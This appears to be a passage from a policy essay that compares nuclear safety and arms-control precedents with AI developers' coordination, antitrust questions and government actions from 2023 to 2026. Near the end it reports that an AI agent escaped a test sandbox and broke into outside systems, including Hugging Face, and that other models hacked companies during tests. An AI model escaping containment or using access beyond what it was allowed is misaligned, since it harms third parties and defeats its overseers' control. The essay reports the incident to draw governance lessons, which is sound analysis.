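One explanation is that neither side would take the first irreversible step. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* describes the offer to Moscow as intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm eventually. The Americans had the same complaint about Gromyko's plan, because they would have destroyed their bombs before they could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Negotiators often solve such problems by dividing the exchange into small matching steps, but that was difficult here because the two sides were giving up different things. The United States could destroy its bombs a few at a time and build more if the deal broke down, but the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had learned about where its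 factories were.

The American monopoly was a deeper problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Even if the United States had kept every promise, its scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned. The Soviet Union would also have had no veto on a commission where it could count on only one other vote. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers agreed on only once each could destroy the other. The comparison supports their view, but the treaty required far less of the superpowers, because both kept their weapons.

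Perhaps no plan could have worked because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the Soviet project sped up after Hiroshima. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered, Baruch's penalties gave him a convenient reason to refuse but did not cause him to. This is hard to prove because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

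American commitment to the Baruch Plan was also doubtful. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the proposal "an early, serious attempt" at control, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it once had. Some officials may have supported the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to take the blame for rejecting it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. If they are right, dropping Baruch's demand about the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The failure would then also be poor evidence against international ownership itself, which was never tried between governments that both wanted it. Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about applying the case to AI, which private companies develop and which is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

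### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents anyone without the right code from arming the weapon, including a thief, a rebellious officer or an ally who takes it. Senior commanders withhold the code until the political leadership authorises the weapon's use. The lock does not restrain a leader who has the code, and it is not meant to make the weapon safer in a fire or a crash.

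The United States needed such locks because it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some under very light American guard. The light guard alarmed members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, became one of the main advocates of the locks. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

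American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on orders from Moscow. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later put locks on its weapons. It is unclear how much the speech influenced this, because Soviet leaders had always wanted tight control over their officers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as a case of cooperation with a rival, and adds that earlier contact between experts can make such cooperation possible.

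The locks avoided nearly all the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. The basic idea revealed little about how American weapons worked. Soviet leaders did not have to admit anything, let in inspectors or build fewer bombs. The Americans also did not need to check whether the Soviet Union used the locks, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons is better off with the locks whatever its rival does. In the two-developer example, the equivalent would be a safety test worth running even when the other developer skips it.

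### Securing Russian weapons and materials

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving a huge stock of weapons and bomb material in countries that could hardly pay their guards. Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to dismantle weapons and secure the rest. The American weapons laboratories also began working directly with the Russian ones. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start this work, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that it was meant to help Russian institutes manage the enormous security risks of those years.

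Much of the work consisted of physical protection (fences, alarms and guards), control (limiting who could reach the material) and accounting (knowing how much there was). Staff at a site cannot tell whether plutonium is missing if it has never been measured. Scientists can measure it without opening the containers by detecting the radiation that comes through the container walls, so staff can check a storeroom regularly.

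From 1994, the United States and Russia exchanged ideas about warhead safety and security. They agreed in advance on what their scientists could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. It helped that the United States provided money and that both governments feared terrorists and smugglers more than they feared each other. Neither had to worry that improving security at its storage sites would put it behind in an arms race.

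The cooperation had limits even in its best years. American officials wanted to see what their money had bought, but Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive sites. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it told the United States that it would end most of the joint work on securing nuclear material. By then Russia had more money and trusted Washington less. There has been no confirmed theft of a Russian warhead, but Russia had its own reasons to prevent one, so the American contribution is hard to measure.

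### China's requests for help

China asked for American lock technology in the early 1980s, when Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's weapons programme, arranged the trip. Agnew's hosts gave him free access to the base and asked him many questions about the American weapons programme, though he said he told them very little. He took their request for lock technology back to Washington.

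Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was at least debatable, since the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to stop bombs from spreading to countries without them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law was probably the stronger obstacle.

China tried again in the 1990s. After a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in February 1994, Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Department of Energy. They believed that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. American designers required *one-point safety*, meaning that a weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off accidentally at a single point.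 Chinese weapons apparently lacked it. The paper also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal had not stopped China from getting the technology, and had left the United States with less influence over how China used it.

Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory that October, and his hosts were particularly interested in cooperating on weapon safety. He recommended four areas of cooperation to Curtis: weapon safety, basic research, civilian work for weapons scientists, and controls on nuclear material. The State Department limited the first stage to preventing the spread of weapons and safeguarding material. Officials from six agencies supervised the exchanges, and most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. This was less blunt than the earlier refusal,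 but the laboratories never worked with China on weapon safety.

Washington's caution had some basis, because China's testing programme made its weapons more capable as well as safer. During the week of Hecker's visit to the laboratory, his hosts tested a nuclear weapon without telling him. They had said that China needed a few more tests to make its weapons safer. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, in a book that Hecker cites, reports that the test during Hecker's visit demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. Zhang also reports that a test in July 1996 showed that Chinese weapons could use an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.

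Work on safeguards went better. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories, and they went on to build the foundations of China's system for tracking nuclear material. They applied it first at the country's two nuclear power plants. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and managers a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

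Seven months later a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox finished a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. An informant had shown in 1995 that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. Suspicion fell on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but he spent months in solitary confinement, and the judge who freed him apologised. The Cox Report ended the laboratory programme.

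Hecker built these contacts and wanted more of them, so he may underestimate the risk of spying. But he also describes how the caution did harm, because Los Alamos lost its direct relationships with Chinese weapons scientists once officials had taken over the programme. Those relationships might have made work on safety possible later.

Some civilian cooperation resumed. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, including on protection against nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, rivalry has since stopped the official contacts there, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

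### Ding's argument about complexity and trust

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain this uneven record in a 2024 study. A government can pass on a simple safety idea by describing it. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans put coded locks on their weapons, they could design their own. Complex technologies are harder to share because much of the necessary knowledge is in the details and in the experience of the people who build them. Sharing that knowledge requires scientists to work together closely, which risks revealing secrets about each side's weapons. Hatz names complexity and trust as the two factors Ding emphasises.

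Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union and Russia to those with China, including attempts at cooperation that failed. The locks on American nuclear weapons in the early 1960s were simple enough to describe in a speech. By the time China asked for help, the Americans were building more sophisticated locks deep inside their weapons, and explaining them would have revealed far more. The exchanges with Russia in the 1990s also involved complicated work, but scientists on both sides had spent years getting to know each other.

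With so few cases, it is difficult to separate the effect of a technology's complexity from everything else that changed. Relations with Moscow were poor in 1962 and much better in 1994. China's request for locks failed in Washington before any engineers could find out how hard the technology was to share. Scholars also know which exchanges worked, and this knowledge may affect which technologies they regard as simple. The United States provided the help every time, so the study cannot show how a weaker country would behave if it had something to teach.

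The Chinese work on safeguards raises another doubt. Measuring plutonium accurately is complicated, and Chinese scientists spent long periods in American laboratories learning to do it. The exchange worked even though Washington did not trust China enough to discuss weapon safety. This fits Ding's claim that complex methods need close cooperation, but also suggests the amount of trust required depends on how much a technology reveals about the weapons. A method for measuring plutonium reveals much less than a method for making a warhead survive an accident.

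### Could safer weapons make a rival bolder?

Helping a rival make its weapons safer could increase the total danger. Suppose a hypothetical country keeps 100 weapons ready to fire, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, so the expected number of incidents is 0.01 a year. A good lock might cut the chance per weapon to 1 in 50,000, which reduces the expected number to 0.002 if nothing else changes. But if the country's leaders then feel safe enough to keep 500 weapons ready, the expected number returns to 0.01, and a deliberate war could be far worse. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe after it had locks for them, and keeping them there would have been harder to justify without the locks.

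Researchers have found a similar problem in models of competition over technology. Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The objection is strongest when a lack of safety holds a rival back. China had reportedly built and tested weapons for decades without American locks or one-point safety, so withholding these did not keep it from having a bomb. Their absence may have kept China from putting more weapons on alert, but Hecker gives no sign that this was why officials refused, and they seem to have worried mainly about spying and the spread of weapons. The locks are also an easier case than China's test programme, because they make a weapon harder to use without making it more powerful.

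AI may be closer to the test programme, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Ding discusses "Permissive Action Links for AI", a term generally used for controls that stop a system from acting without authorisation. A developer could easily describe to a rival a rule that two people must approve certain actions, but could not easily describe a control that depends on how it trains its model. RAND considers technical cooperation with China risky for this reason. It suggests starting with incident reporting and risk management methods, which would also be easier subjects for the AI talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026.

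## American nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set common safety standards and inspect their reactors. Of the precedents for coordination between companies, INPO comes closest to an agreement on safety itself, and it is an obvious comparison for the self-regulatory body that AI developers have planned. But the utilities were not racing a wartime enemy to build power stations, and a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money without endangering the country.

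### Why the utilities founded INPO

The accident began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. A valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake before they closed off the leak. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted it to warn other plants, but it never did.

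The accident soon hurt other utilities too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, temporarily closed reactors of the same make and stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. In October 1979 a presidential commission concluded that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

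Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of the utilities' motives. Industry officials said that before the accident the utilities had been "independent baronies" that kept to themselves. Afterwards, utility leaders believed that a disaster at any one plant could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

This shared risk does not by itself make every company careful. Suppose an accident would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion, and one of them can save $10 million by skipping maintenance, which raises its chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. Its own expected loss is only $1 million, so it gains by skipping, while the other 25 together face an expected loss of $25 million. The numbers are invented, and the owner of a wrecked reactor would usually lose far more than the other utilities. But the example suggests why the utilities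 wanted someone to watch the weakest of them instead of relying on each company's self-interest.

### How INPO inspects and grades plants

INPO writes performance objectives, which describe what a well-run plant should achieve, and its inspectors look for evidence that a plant falls short. One objective in 1985 was that managers should monitor work at the station to improve it. The inspectors' notes on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, are among papers that the company's president, John Austin (1988), later sent to the NRC. The inspectors found that managers took too little part in day-to-day supervision of staff, and noted a related finding from the year before. They recommended that managers spend more time watching operators and maintenance crews at work.

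The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for a single inspection and could not come from the utility under review. Each team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings. The teams avoided checklists because a plant can satisfy every rule and still be badly run.

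INPO also posts useful lessons from accidents and near misses on a private website, removing the plant's name so that a utility can warn its competitors without revealing that the mistake was its own. By 1982 the NRC was also receiving some of INPO's incident reports, as it told a campaign group that had asked for documents (NRC, 1982). In 1985 INPO set up an academy to accredit the utilities' training programmes, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

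Each inspection produces a grade from 1 (best) to 5. When the oil spill commission examined the system, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a closed room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO recognized only the plants with a 1.

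The chief executives seem to take this seriously. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one industry executive as saying that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately". At the meeting, utilities can also learn of a struggling plant and offer to lend it experienced staff. Executives who have built careers around INPO are likely to speak well of it, but they also have financial reasons to listen.

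### Insurance and the regulator

The utilities insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. It charges less for sites with good INPO grades and requires customers to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight. As of the oil spill commission's review, no utility had ever tried to do without INPO. Membership is therefore hard to avoid in practice, although the law does not require it. In the earlier example of two developers, the inspections raise the chance of catching a company that skips a test, and the higher premium is part of the penalty.

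INPO cannot revoke a licence or order a reactor to shut down, so it depends on the NRC, which can do both. At the time of the oil spill commission's study, the two organisations met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC about plants with serious problems. A chief executive who ignored INPO's private criticism could therefore expect attention from the NRC, which could publish its findings, impose fines and close the plant.

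The threat of NRC action also gave utilities a reason to fix problems early, because they could then hope to avoid both an order and new rules for the whole industry. Self-regulation would have been weaker without this threat, because INPO's board consists mostly of the executives INPO has to criticise.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

INPO's hardest test was at the Peach Bottom plant. In December 1984 its inspectors found that the plant was getting worse, and told Philadelphia Electric's two most senior executives that they were worried about supervision and the company's "culture". The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than usual. In January 1986 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5.

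Pate sent more letters over the following months and met the executives privately. In June 1986 the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for mistakes by four licensed operators and described the operating staff as complacent. After another early inspection in October, INPO raised the grade to a 4.

At the end of 1986 the company put a General Electric engineer on each shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented these outsiders. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw in the control room. When nothing changed, they went to the NRC, which received their information on 24 March 1987 (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, because operators had been sleeping on duty.

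Philadelphia Electric's own interviews later turned up much more. According to Pate's summary in Austin's papers, witnesses described operators playing video games and holding rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in the room was asleep. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews, and relented in December 1987 only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

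The company blamed the operators. INPO and a panel of five industry experts thought the problem was mainly at headquarters, where managers had ignored or played down warnings for years. In September 1987 the company told the NRC that the problem was mostly at the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, responded with what his spokesman called the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give. The company's chief operating officer then told a member of the panel that he had expected roughly that reaction. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5.

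On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but pointed out that apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for it. A recent reorganisation had mostly moved the same managers into new positions. Pate offered to meet the whole board, and asked the company to show the letter to the leaders of the NRC, the company's insurer and the utilities that owned part of the plant.

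Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC at the end of January with a note claiming that it raised "no new substantive issues". He accepted full responsibility on behalf of management, and reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for a new head of its nuclear operations. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. Some of the changes had begun before Pate's letter, so INPO was not responsible for all of them.

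The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The closure had cost the company about $250 million, mostly for work on the plant and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC had proposed a record fine of $1.25 million, but this was only 0.5% of the cost of the closure, so being unable to run the reactors was a much larger penalty.

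The oil spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when utilities learned that INPO had power, but Pate's own account contradicts its claims that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's shutdown order and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. The plant kept its licence to operate for more than a year after it received a 5, and the NRC acted on information from the General Electric engineers. INPO had correctly seen in 1984 that supervision was poor, but 27 months of private warnings did not fix it. The closure gave the company a reason to listen, and INPO then persuaded the company's board to look beyond the operators.

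### What the safety figures can show

The most common measure of how well a plant runs is how often its reactor shuts down automatically because of a problem, which engineers call a *scram*. According to industry figures, the typical American reactor had about seven automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. The oil spill commission also reports that "collective radiation accident rates", apparently meaning the radiation doses workers received, fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

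INPO was only one possible cause of the improvement. After Three Mile Island the NRC wrote many new rules, and utilities rebuilt their control rooms and trained operators on simulators. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and new plants tend to have more faults until their staff get used to them. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. At that price, seven scrams a year would cost $70 million per reactor, while INPO's whole budget in 2010 was about $950,000 per reactor.

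In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, according to Camacho. But every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so the researchers had no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to tougher rules and enforcement after the accident, and to anti-nuclear campaigners, who forced utilities and regulators to confront faults at particular plants.

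The absence of another meltdown since 1979 is good evidence that American nuclear plants are not extremely dangerous, but it cannot show whether INPO made them three times safer or ten times safer. American reactors have accumulated roughly 4,500 years of service in that time. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of melting down in any year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no meltdown in that period. With a risk of 1 in 5,000, the chance would be about 40 per cent, although a fleet of 100 such reactors would suffer a meltdown every 50 years on average. Frequent small failures such as scrams are more informative, provided that preventing them also prevents the rare large ones.

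### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, discovered a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked fittings, and the boric acid in it had eaten into the lid. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

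NRC investigators found signs that the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998 and that the plant's owner had missed several chances to find it. Managers had left deposits of boric acid on the lid instead of cleaning them off and looking underneath. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002.

The NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concludes that the near miss was preventable and attributes it to the failure of the regulator, the owner and the industry to follow up on what other plants had experienced. American plants had seen two similar cases of corrosion, both in 1987. INPO therefore failed at its central task, which was to make utilities learn from each other's problems. The case also weakens the argument that INPO and the NRC back each other up. A second inspector adds much safety only if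 it makes different mistakes from the first, and here both overlooked the same evidence for years.

### Secrecy and closeness to the industry

INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public, including people who live near the plants. The NRC refused to release the reports in 1984, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, because the government can withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally make public. Four judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice.

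Defenders of the secrecy argue that the reports depend on workers' comments, and that workers speak more frankly when they know their words will not appear in a newspaper. A utility might also hide problems if a bad grade could frighten investors or help someone suing it. These are good reasons to protect what workers say, but weaker reasons to hide the grade. Peach Bottom's neighbours had a strong interest in knowing that it had received a 5. Utilities don't object to publicity when the grade is good. Holtec International's *Palisades’ Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant’s Restart* (July 2026) mentioned that a plant under the leadership of Holtec's new nuclear chief had "achieved an INPO 1 rating".

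The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently, and has questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO's supporters reply that industry money lets it offer salaries that a government agency cannot match, and that visiting experts from other plants know where to look for problems. Pate's letter to Philadelphia Electric shows that INPO could be severe, but he wrote it after the NRC had closed the plant, when other utilities had good reason to distance themselves from the plant.

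The NRC may now be relying too much on INPO. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. The NRC plans to cut its routine inspections by 40 per cent, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, its past success is a poor reason to weaken the NRC.

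### Competition between reactor companies

Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state regulators, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that antitrust law worries regulated utilities less than it worries oil companies, which also have more trade secrets to protect. Nuclear plants also mostly used a few similar designs, so a lesson from one often applied to another.

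Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the 1990s onwards, and many nuclear plants now compete to sell power, yet every utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. This competition is a mild test of INPO, however, because buyers cannot tell which plant their power came from and no plant can win the whole market with a better reactor.

Start-ups trying to sell new kinds of reactor may be a harder test for INPO. A Department of Energy pilot programme for such companies aimed to start chain reactions by 4 July 2026. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in it belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to a framework that utilities had built around large conventional reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers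 tend to question any cost that does not directly help them make money, and have not yet seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable.

INPO's executives expect more companies to join as their designs become real plants, and INPO has confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies. Insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so they may also press the start-ups to join.

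## What AI developers and the US government arranged from 2023 to 2026

AI developers began cooperating in 2023, before any accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and had no regulator to enforce their promises. The nuclear utilities had founded their institute within nine months of that accident, and a federal regulator could close a plant that ignored the institute. By December 2026, six AI companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors, and three were planning a self-regulatory body that would set rules for its members. Congress had considered shielding agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law but had not passed a bill.

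### Voluntary schemes in 2023

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined later. Just Security notes that the Forum has helped its members share information, but that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up is a member. A warning shared through the Forum may therefore not reach a developer that needs it.

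Leading developers also made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that summer, and eight more companies joined them in September. They agreed to test their systems before commercial release, let outsiders test them too, protect their models from theft and share information about risks. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* notes that a company would face no punishment for breaking its commitments.

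Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more demanding scheme, *coordinated pausing*, in the same year. Felstead describes its five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
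5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step changes the incentives in the earlier example of two developers. A developer that finds a danger and pauses alone falls behind its rival, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If the rival has to pause too, the developer loses much less by finding the danger. But the rival then has to pause because somebody else's model failed, and will want to argue that its own model is different. Someone has to decide which models are similar, and developers would have to trust that person with details of unreleased work. The scheme also needs common tests, because otherwise a developer could avoid every pause by testing badly.

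### Government intervention and the Hugging Face incident

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The review was voluntary, but that month the government also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

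In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped from a closed environment during a test of its hacking ability. It broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had hacked three companies during tests that were left connected to the internet because of a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner.

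In the earlier two-developer example, testing is the safe choice, but here the tests caused the harm. A promise to test more would not have prevented it. Developers might have done more good by promptly reporting incidents to each other, since a developer that hears of one escape can check whether its own test environments have the same fault.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each developer, developers would coordinate on how fast to proceed, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI reached agreements with outside evaluators in November.

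The first step would provide the verification that the second needs, because evaluators who can see a company's internal work could tell whether it had kept a promise to slow down. It is also the easiest step, because a contract between one developer and its evaluator doesn't commit the developer to anything its rivals do, and so raises little antitrust risk. But the contract imposes no penalty unless the developer agrees in advance to act on what the evaluator finds.

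Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver because of the second step. Anthropic had already said in June that a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic thought that a company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. By Anthropic's standard, an American waiver would remove only one obstacle, because it could not bring in developers from other countries.

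### Why a pause is riskier than a warning

The legal objection to a pause is that rival developers could profit from it at their customers' expense, which is why courts distrust agreements to restrict output. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each expect $15 billion from customers next year, and each plans to spend $10 billion on a better model, mainly for fear of losing customers to the other. Each would keep $5 billion. If they agree not to build the new models and their share of customers stays the same, each keeps $15 billion. They would gain from the delay even if the new models were perfectly safe, and their customers would go without a better product. A judge who reads the agreement can't easily tell whether the developers were motivated more by fear of an accident or by saving $10 billion each.

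Two AI developers can share a warning about how attackers got past one company's safeguards and still compete as before. The danger is that the people sharing these warnings also start discussing release dates or prices.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on this distinction in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, where they promised to judge the sharing of technical threat information under the rule of reason. The statement describes how officials expect to enforce the law, but it does not bind courts or prevent private lawsuits.

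The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange threat information without antitrust liability. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress renewed it in February 2026, but only until the end of September. The Act deals with attacks on computer systems, so it is a poor fit for a warning that a model can help design a pathogen or has learned to deceive its testers.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security notes that these procedures often take months, which is too long when a danger is urgent. The department can move faster, as it did for medical distributors in 2020. Even with a favorable letter, states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

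The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would limit the damages two developers could face for jointly building a better test for hacking ability, if they notified both agencies. It would not cover an agreement to withhold models that failed the test.

Just Security uses distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, as an example of how legal fears prevent useful cooperation. According to public reports cited in a Senate press release, Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American models. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so people it blocks can start again elsewhere unless it tells competitors what to look for. Distillation is a fair example of a gap in the law, but developers have a commercial reason to cooperate against it, because each wants to stop others from copying its models.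 They have much less commercial reason to tell competitors about an embarrassing accident.

### Who wanted an exemption

The developers asked for different things. Anthropic wanted protection for pacing, whereas OpenAI's policy chief said that developers needed no waiver for the safety talks they were already holding. Google supported a bill that would protect sharing threat information and collaborating on what Google's head of government affairs called "much-needed standard and benchmarks".

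The Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. But the administration was hostile to a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

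Critics of concentration have reason to worry that coordination on safety could create a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. The leading developers could agree on tests too expensive for start-ups, which have no seat in the Frontier Model Forum, where the larger companies talk. But a pause that binds only the leaders gives smaller developers time to catch up. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to common standards that everyone must meet than to a short pause by the leading companies. Yet the law treats the standards more gently than the pause.

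Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but he also rejects a general exemption. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. A friendlier administration would not remove all of the risk, because private parties can sue too. At least one lawsuit already concerns alleged coordination to slow AI.

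### The Banks–Schiff exemption

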